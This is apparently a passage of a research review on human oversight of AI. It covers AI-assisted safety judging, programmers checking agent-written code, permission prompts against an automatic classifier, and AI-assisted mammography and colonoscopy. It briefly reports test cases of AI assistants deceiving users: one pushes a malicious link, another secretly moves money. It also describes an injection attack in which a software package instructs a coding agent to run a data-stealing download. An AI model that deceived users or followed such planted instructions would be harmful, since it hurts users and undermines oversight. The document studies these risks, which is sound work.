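The reason lies in how the AI split the questions. In one conversation, a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten parts about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In another record, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 parts about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them confidently and put no questions to the person. None of the parts covered whether the assistant was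 behaving suspiciously. Guessing would get about half of such yes-or-no questions right, so a score of zero suggests that some of the final answers did not address the question.

Earlier objections to splitting up judgement concerned harmful plans that no single subtask reveals. Here the split also removed the overseer's original question, whether this assistant can be trusted, before any person saw a subtask, and the people judging could not have seen from the screen that it was missing. The AI's confidence in its gardening facts made things worse, because it kept the AI from asking for help. Xu and colleagues propose instructing the model to produce subtasks that evaluate the assistant's behaviour. They also suggest preserving the context by showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted.

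Each dataset had only 4 to 46 test questions, so the size of each gain or loss is uncertain. The failure on deception is easier to believe than the gains, because readers can see why it happened by reading the subtasks.

### A larger test on safety tasks

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on 3,957 questions and tried to fix both forms of help. The tasks included spotting lies, judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe and detecting sabotage. They chose tasks that were difficult for current models, so people and AI started with similar accuracy. Committees of three people got 62.5% right, and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%.

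Routing questions between people and AI had more to offer here than in the previous study. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, and perfect routing would have reached 78.0% accuracy. Pairing an AI with people also had more potential than pairing it with a second AI. On held-out test questions, perfect routing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini would have reached 74.9%, compared with at least 78.1% for either model paired with people. This supports the argument that people are worth keeping because their weaknesses differ from those of AI judges.

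Routing captured almost none of this. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and partner. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below the better single judge. They also tried a router based on the content of a question, guided by patterns Xu and colleagues had found. It captured more of people's useful corrections than a router based on the AI's consistency, but it overrode more correct AI answers.

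The revised assistance showed three candidate answers in random order, without confidence scores. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because two large effects nearly cancelled out. People with help gave about 190 more correct answers than people without it on the questions that Sonnet got right, but about 220 fewer on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, where accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. An improved version of subtask delegation raised overall accuracy to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini had got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

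The second effect matters more for an overseer. When the AI is right, the person's agreement doesn't change the outcome. The person is there to catch errors, and with help people caught fewer of them. On plans for agents that would have been unsafe to carry out, people's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with three candidates and to 84.9% with subtask delegation.

Hiding the ranking did not stop people from finding the answer the AI ranked first. On a set of questions about lying, when the top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than random picking. The explanation attached to the top-ranked answer may have been more persuasive, or people may have tended towards the same wrong answers as the model.

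The researchers collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so differences between the groups may account for some of these effects. The assistants also could not search the web, which probably made their help worse on factual questions. On one dataset, an early version of the data showed an effect in the wrong direction because the unaided committees had about seven members and the assisted ones about three, and larger committees vote more accurately. The researchers then removed the extra votes.

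### Judges who know that the AI is usually right

People in all these experiments had minutes at most to check an answer, but Recchia and colleagues gave their participants much longer. Their 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery or translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct. They then read a full answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final estimate.

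GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After about 16 hours of research each, the participants were right on 74%, or 73% if GPT-4 had also suggested questions for them to research. They did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

The participants' comments suggest why research made them more confident in wrong answers. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and took that as confirmation. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", so the AI had to be correct. But failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence if the searcher does not know where to look. For GPT-4's wrong answers, experts in the four fields judged that only 39% of the research questions it had suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

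People's confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so the research gave them some signal. That signal was too weak to make them reject the answer they had already read, even though they had recorded their own estimates first.

Raters benefited from evidence-only assistance, in which they read quotations without knowing the AI's verdict, whereas Recchia's participants read the verdict before looking for evidence and did not benefit. This fits Endsley's point that people start from the machine's recommendation. However, the two tasks differ in too many ways for a proper comparison, since checking a sentence about strawberries is much easier than deciding a point of evidence law. A direct test would give the same people the same sources, showing the verdict either before or after the sources.

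### Right answers without understanding

All of these studies measure accuracy, but none measures situation awareness. Nobody stopped a rater to ask what the AI had done, what it had overlooked or what might follow from its mistake. The closest evidence is the written explanations that Recchia and colleagues collected, which mostly show how little some people had understood.

A person can have high accuracy with low awareness, or the reverse. In the long-story questions with subtask delegation, the person could match the AI's score without opening the story. A rater who studies an agent's plan closely may understand it well and still give the wrong verdict on a hard question. This difference hardly matters to a company that only needs correct labels, but it matters to an overseer who will have to act on the next case without a label.

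Participants in these experiments were also given the question to answer, such as whether a particular sentence was correct or a particular conversation was deceptive. An overseer often has to think of the question first, as with the missing discounts in the billing migration, and none of these experiments tested whether AI help makes people more or less likely to do so.

Hybridization sends people only the cases the AI is unsure about, so they rarely see an ordinary one. This may limit how much they learn, a problem that a single session cannot reveal. The fact-checkers who improved so much between the first wave and the third had worked on easy sentences as well as doubtful ones, and it is unknown whether they would have improved on doubtful sentences alone. An experimenter could find out by training one group on both kinds and another on only doubtful ones, then taking the AI away and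 giving both groups cases that it had judged confidently but wrongly.

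## Experiments with programmers using AI agents

Unlike the fact-checkers, a programmer who gets a new function from an agent has to decide what to check. Programming is also convenient for experimenters, who can plant a defect in the agent's code and test whether the programmer repaired it.

### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function directly into the participant's file. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and reopen a brief that listed all the requirements. Before submitting the code, they had to run it through a set of automatic checks and pass. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

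The researchers decided in advance what the agent would get wrong. Each participant twice received correct code, twice received code with a silent defect, and twice received code that visibly failed the checks and included a comment stating the problem.

Participants repaired 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence also hardly varied with task difficulty. Only one of 12 participants repaired the hardest defect, but average confidence on that task was 4.08.

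Other programmers have shown the same unwarranted confidence. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements of what must be true at some point in a program. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both kinds of judgement. Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall.

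Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the tasks where they repaired the defect, 62% against 43%. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that people may have used these pauses to read the code and think about unusual cases. But the longer time includes repairing the defect and testing the repair, so it does not show that five more minutes of reading would have helped those who missed the defect find it. Data from eye-tracking glasses and a heart-rate watch did not reliably predict who would succeed.

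### Where the checking broke down

Almost everyone checked something. The researchers followed each of the 71 tasks through the steps that usually led to a repair:

| Step | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory ones | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
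| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Repaired the defect | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.

The largest drop was from the number of tasks in which participants checked something to the number in which they checked something relevant. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its work.

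One task shows why that was not enough. The agent had to write a function that added up each member's charges, subtracting refunds and leaving out cancelled charges. Its code treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. A participant who tested a cancelled charge would see the right answer, because the code handled cancellations correctly. But someone who entered a charge of $50 and a refund of $50 would get a total of $50 instead of zero.

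Nine of the 12 participants who received this defect repaired it. In the hardest task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes when one began exactly as another ended. The difference may arise because people know from everyday life that a refund should reduce a bill, but have no everyday reason to think about the boundary between two time slots. If so, knowing the setting helps an overseer decide what to test as well as how to interpret the result.

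In five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Similarly, some students in the life-support simulator opened contradictory readings but did not take them in. Both groups reached the first level of situation awareness but not the second.

Running a test is routine work that an AI could do without depriving the overseer of much, but most of the unsuccessful participants went wrong in deciding what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could point out which requirements no test has covered, which would help with that decision and still leave it to the person. They did not test such a tool.

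### Skill, feedback and visible failures

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to the repair rate. This fits the claim that people gain the knowledge needed to supervise a task by doing it, and that frequently delegating it is a poor substitute. The evidence is limited because participants rated their own skill and there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

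Participants also improved during the session, from 10 repairs in 36 tasks in the first round to 18 in 35 in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first solutions had done. The share who made extra checks stayed at just over 91%, but more of them recognised the defect. Seeing their mistakes may have taught them what to look for, or they may have benefited from practice. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because everyone got both feedback and practice.

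The effect of a visible failure seemed brief. When a silent defect came in the task right after the failure, participants repaired it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they repaired it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). The natural interpretation is that failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

The 9.1% calls for caution because it comes from only six people and is far below the 39% detection rate when the silent defect came before the visible failure. If suspicion had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about 39%. The difference between 50% and 9.1% remained statistically significant after an adjustment for task difficulty, but chance probably exaggerated it. The result is only a hint that planted errors may keep overseers alert for just a short time.

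The experiment was easier than real oversight in one respect. The brief contained every requirement, so a participant could in principle compare the code with it line by line. The overseer of the billing migration can't check negotiated discounts this way, because no written requirement mentions them.

### Approving one command at a time

A permission prompt asks for a quicker judgement than a finished function does, usually in the middle of other work.

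Anthropic compared how people and an AI classifier respond to dangerous commands. The classifier can replace most permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and blocks actions it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing harmful ran. The experimenters also tested the classifier on the same commands.

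People stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the check stopped 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped six that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
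| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company used both, and a command ran only when the person and the check each allowed it, they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the check would stop alone.

The table also bears on the argument that people are worth keeping because they make different mistakes from an AI. In this experiment, people overlooked most of the commands that the check missed. They stopped only 5% of them, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check stopped.

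The 0.6-point figure may underestimate what a person could add, because these testers were answering every prompt themselves. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. If the check handled routine commands and a fresh person caught 17% of the 116 dangerous commands it missed, that person would stop about 20, and together they would stop almost 91%. The gain is still small, and this estimate assumes that people would stay as alert when they knew the check had already approved a command.

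The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. It is stronger evidence than a high approval rate, because here approval was always the wrong answer. But differences between testers could explain part of the fall if those who got through 50 prompts also clicked fastest.

The testers had little reason to care about the outcome, because they worked in an environment set up for the study and a deleted database would not have been theirs. Some may also have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. A programmer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a programmer working alone on a deadline. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that a prompt alone does not make people read a command, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often real users would catch a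 harmful one.

The testers also lacked knowledge that might give a person an advantage, since they had no history with the project and no colleagues with unfinished work on a remote branch. The danger of a "clearly dangerous" command is visible in its text, and an AI can read text at least as well as a person can. It would take a different experiment to find out whether people do better on commands that are dangerous only because of what the user meant or whose job the agent is about to cancel.

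The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Judging a check also requires knowing how often it blocks harmless commands. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the experiment when it made the automatic check the default for many customers.

The software developer Simon Willison accepts that requiring constant approval does not produce safe behaviour, but notes that the check still misses 11% of harmful actions. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting malicious instructions, and describes an attack that neither a person nor a check may be able to recognise. In this attack, a software package includes instructions for the agent to download files with an ordinary-looking command before running the tests, and the program that downloads them also steals data. Limiting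 the data the agent can reach would help, but reading the command more carefully would not.

Anthropic still advises users to personally review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Its experiment suggests that another approval prompt would not be enough. One possibility is to review the whole plan, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands.

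### Learning a library with and without AI

If programming skill helps people find silent defects, it matters whether they still learn it when an AI writes the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial with 52 programmers, most of them junior. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks that required it. Half could use web search and written instructions. The other half also had a GPT-4o-based chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request.

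Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the concepts behind the library, could read code and could find errors. The researchers chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code. Participants had known a quiz would follow, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference is substantial, at about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and was largest on questions about finding errors. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but this could easily be due to chance.

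Shen and Tamkin think people learned by getting stuck. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for those with AI, and more of their errors involved the library itself. One such error appears when a program creates an operation but never waits for it to run. To fix it, a programmer has to understand how Trio schedules tasks, which the quiz also tested. Participants who copied the AI's code out by hand took longer than those who pasted it but scored no better.

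The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
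| Let it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find errors or confirm their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The two people with the highest scores had let the AI write their code, as had the four who scored 39%, but these two asked questions about the code afterwards. People who repeatedly had the AI troubleshoot their code learned least and were also the slowest, so delegating did not save them time.

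These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Someone who asks about concepts may be a better programmer or more interested in the library, and someone who is struggling has more reason to ask for help with errors. So although the trial shows that access to the assistant reduced learning on average, it does not show that a person who switched from delegation to questions would gain 30 points.

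Other trials found different average effects, but their results also varied with how people used the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Participants in the first of these experiments also chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so self-selection could explain the repeated pattern.

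All this concerns learning a general skill. An overseer also needs to understand the particular code that the agent has just produced.

### How well programmers know code they did not write

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, researchers and professional developers each write one short program by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. For a third program, the participants read only the description. The experimenter then put errors into all three programs, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them.

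| Code | Errors found | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People who prompted an AI and fitted its output into a program gained a good part of the knowledge they would have gained by writing the program themselves. They learned less if they copied the task description into their prompts and kept most of the generated code.

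The AI also cut average programming time from almost 25 minutes to under 15. For a program that somebody will check only once, saving ten minutes may seem worth 30 seconds of extra searching and a few missed errors. Screen recordings showed that participants tested about as much with AI as without, so they did not use the saved time to check their work more thoroughly. As in the driving studies, people relieved of routine work did not supervise more closely, although these participants had no particular reason to keep testing once their program seemed to work.

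The experiment probably makes writing code by hand look more useful for oversight than it is. The experimenter added the errors after the participants had finished, so anyone who remembered the original could notice that a line had changed. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their handwritten code by memory, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Memory helps little when the agent itself made the error, because the overseer has never seen another version of the line.

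In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared an AI agent with a limited chatbot. They randomly gave computer science students one of the two tools for building a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a larger board, and analysed the results of 54 students. The agent edited the student's files, while the chatbot could not see them and gave only general advice and snippets of up to five lines, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers used the chatbot instead of banning AI because people in such studies often ignore a ban. In early pilots for the Trio trial, a quarter to a third of the participants who were not supposed to use AI used it anyway.

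The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Both groups then answered unannounced questions about their own code. On the questions about JavaScript, which controlled the game's rules, the agent group scored 64% and the chatbot group 95%. The agent group was also much worse at recognising which of two equivalent snippets came from their own project (59% against 96%) and at stating what a piece of code was for (63% against 86%).

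The groups scored about the same on one type of question, which asked what would happen to the game if a certain line of code changed (74% for the agent group and 75% for the chatbot group). Of everything measured in these experiments, this came closest to the third level of situation awareness, foreseeing consequences. Balepur and colleagues think the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent may still learn how the website behaves without knowing its code. The second explanation would be good news for overseers, who need to predict harm more often than they need to recognise a snippet of code.

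The researchers also asked everyone to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because the agent group started with better code but understood it less. In a statistical model, these two effects almost cancelled out. A company that measured only how well its programmers extended their projects would have missed this loss of understanding.

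The students recognised when they did not understand their code. Those who said they understood it tended to score higher, and Oertel and colleagues found the same among their participants. The people who missed silent defects were highly confident, but they were judging whether their program was right. That is harder than judging how well one understands a program, because it depends on errors one has not noticed. Students who used the agent still said they would prefer it for new tasks.

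Reading the agent's changes may recover some of the lost understanding. The seven students who approved changes file by file at least once averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at least once sent another prompt without reviewing the previous changes. But these groups are small, and the students who approved changes file by file had scored higher on a programming quiz before they began. They still averaged less than the students who had written their own code.

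## Clinical studies of AI-assisted reading

Most of the experiments with programmers involved a few dozen people for an hour or two. Medical researchers have run far larger trials of dividing review work between AI and experts, in ordinary clinics, and doctors usually learn later whether a judgement was right. The largest trials are in breast screening, where radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from women who mostly have no symptoms and decide whom to recall for further tests. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each examination, but many countries have too few radiologists to sustain this.

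Hospitals use AI in two main ways to help read medical images. In triage, the AI scores each examination, and the score determines how many experts read it. In detection support, the AI marks suspicious places on the image while the expert reads it, which changes where the expert looks.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) combined the two. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. With AI, the procedure was as follows:

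1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start but read the image without marks.
4. If the score was 8 or more, the radiologist then turned on the AI's marks and looked again.
5. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her, or sent a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

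For roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the AI was obviously wrong.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. These add interval cancers, which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

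| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among them | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings. Most of that reduction follows from the rule, since only 7.2% of examinations scored 10 and got a second reader. The rate of referral to meetings hardly differed (3.8% against 3.7%), so there was no sign that people reading alone become anxious and refer more cases.

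Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mostly small and not yet in the lymph nodes, and 23 had not spread beyond where they began. But radiologists with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be faint on a mammogram, than those without AI (31 versus 40). The difference may be due to chance, but an overall total would hide this sort of blind spot.

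The interval cancer results are harder to interpret. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that the AI procedure is not much worse on this measure and may be better. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm.

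### What the radiologists kept

In MASAI, a radiologist still read every examination and decided whether to recall the woman. The AI replaced the second reader in most cases and suggested where to look again. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall them. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience were allowed to read alone.

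An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, shows how unevenly the cancers fell across the scores:

| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 1 in 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 1 in 14 |

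At 50 readings an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read low-scoring images for about 100 hours to find one cancer. Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies here. A hospital might decide to let the AI clear these images alone, but it would risk missing cancers. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same AI in which only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10, so more than half of the cancers that screening missed had a score that would now get a single reader.

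The MASAI researchers deliberately showed radiologists the AI's scores, expecting low scores to make them more hesitant to recall healthy women and high scores to make them less likely to overlook cancers. False alarms did not rise, so the scores seem to have done no harm in that respect. Lång and colleagues nevertheless warn that good results could lead people to over-rely on the AI over time. Other trials avoid influencing radiologists' judgement in this way. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each case without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the case to a meeting even if neither had flagged it.

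Lång and colleagues estimated that one radiologist would have needed 4.6 months less for the readings of about 40,000 women in the AI group than for those of about 40,000 women in the other group. They did not measure the time actually saved, and nobody measured how radiologists used it. Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time on more complex work with patients, and Gommers, quoted by AJMC, hopes that they can "focus on other clinical tasks". That is sensible for a hospital with too few radiologists, but they would give the freed attention to other work, so MASAI offers no evidence that people who hand over routine checks will look more deeply at the cases they keep.

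### When the AI is wrong

A screening trial contains too few AI errors of any one kind to show how radiologists respond to them, so other researchers have introduced errors deliberately. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 ratings wrong.

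| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* reports that the very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average. Their expertise protected them only partly. These figures compare different mammograms rather than the same mammogram with and without a suggestion, so they cannot show exactly how many correct judgements the wrong ratings overturned. The AI was also wrong on 30% of images, which is much worse than one a hospital would buy. The experiment could therefore overstate how much wrong suggestions mislead radiologists, or understate it if the frequent errors put them on their guard.

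In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the British screening programme read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, however, they correctly cleared 39%, up from 21% unaided.

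So the absence of a mark caused the harm. However, the AI round always came second, and readers who had become more reluctant to recall people for any reason would show both changes. Six weeks alone seem unlikely to have changed readers with a median of 14 years' experience so much. The AI also displayed a suspicion score with each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers.

False alarms can mislead people too, especially beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans for weak bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI wrongly marked a scan, inexperienced readers called it unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings either way. They may have been able to dismiss a false mark by checking only the marked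 spot, whereas checking an unmarked image requires searching all of it.

Eye-tracking suggests why it is dangerous when AI fails to mark a lesion. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the gaze of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and took about as long per examination (30.8 seconds, compared with 29.4 without it). They spent longer on the areas containing lesions and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area, compared with 11.1%). The researchers call this a more efficient search, which it is as long as the AI has marked the right places. But because attention shifts from the rest of the breast to the marked areas, radiologists have less chance of noticing a lesion the AI missed.

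MASAI's radiologists read each image before turning on the AI's marks, which should limit this problem, although they already knew the risk score. The trial did not compare this order with showing the marks from the start, so its results don't show how much reading first helped.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

While all these studies measured how people perform with AI, a Polish study measured how doctors perform after using AI, once it is turned off. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark possible growths in the video as they appear. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

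AI marking generally raises the adenoma detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomized trials that found a rise of 8.1 percentage points. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies that found a gain among American doctors of every skill level. The extra finds may matter less than their number suggests. In the trial reported in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, these were mainly tiny adenomas, and doctors detected advanced ones at about the same rate with and without AI.

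Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI arrived, a timetable switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors kept working both ways. The researchers compared the three months before with the three months after:

| Period | AI during the procedure | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
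|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0089). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they have to work without it.

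The study cannot prove this, because the introduction of AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the records lack a reason for the examination in 37% of cases. Busier doctors may also have hurried, and the study had no data on how long each inspection took.

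The third row of the table fits such explanations. If AI normally raises detection, doctors using it should have beaten their earlier rate of 28.4%, but they reached only 25.3%. Either their skill had fallen so far that the AI could not make up for it, or there were fewer adenomas to find.

The drop was also uneven. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they were highest at the start, as one would expect if those centres had an unusually good first three months by chance. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, and there is no obvious reason why AI would affect them so much more. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

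The drop may not be a loss of skill, even if AI did cause it. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, so they discount the passage of time as an explanation. The same argument makes it doubtful that three months of part-time AI use could erode those skills. A lapse of attention on days without AI is more plausible. It would be just as bad for patients but much easier to reverse.

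Responses to the study were cautious. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, questioned a further claim by Budzyń and colleagues that earlier trials found a benefit from AI partly because exposure to it had weakened the doctors' unassisted work. MASAI allows a rough check of that idea in breast screening. Its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it. Without it, they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in the programme before the trial, so there is no sign that using AI in some sessions made them worse in the others.

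Two follow-up studies found no loss of skill in colonoscopy either. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its rooms, and found that detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. A published comment on the study called this "a reassuring signal".

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers had taken it away. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

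| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors improved while using the AI's marks. Afterwards they were no better or worse than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. The experienced doctors showed no detectable change in any phase.

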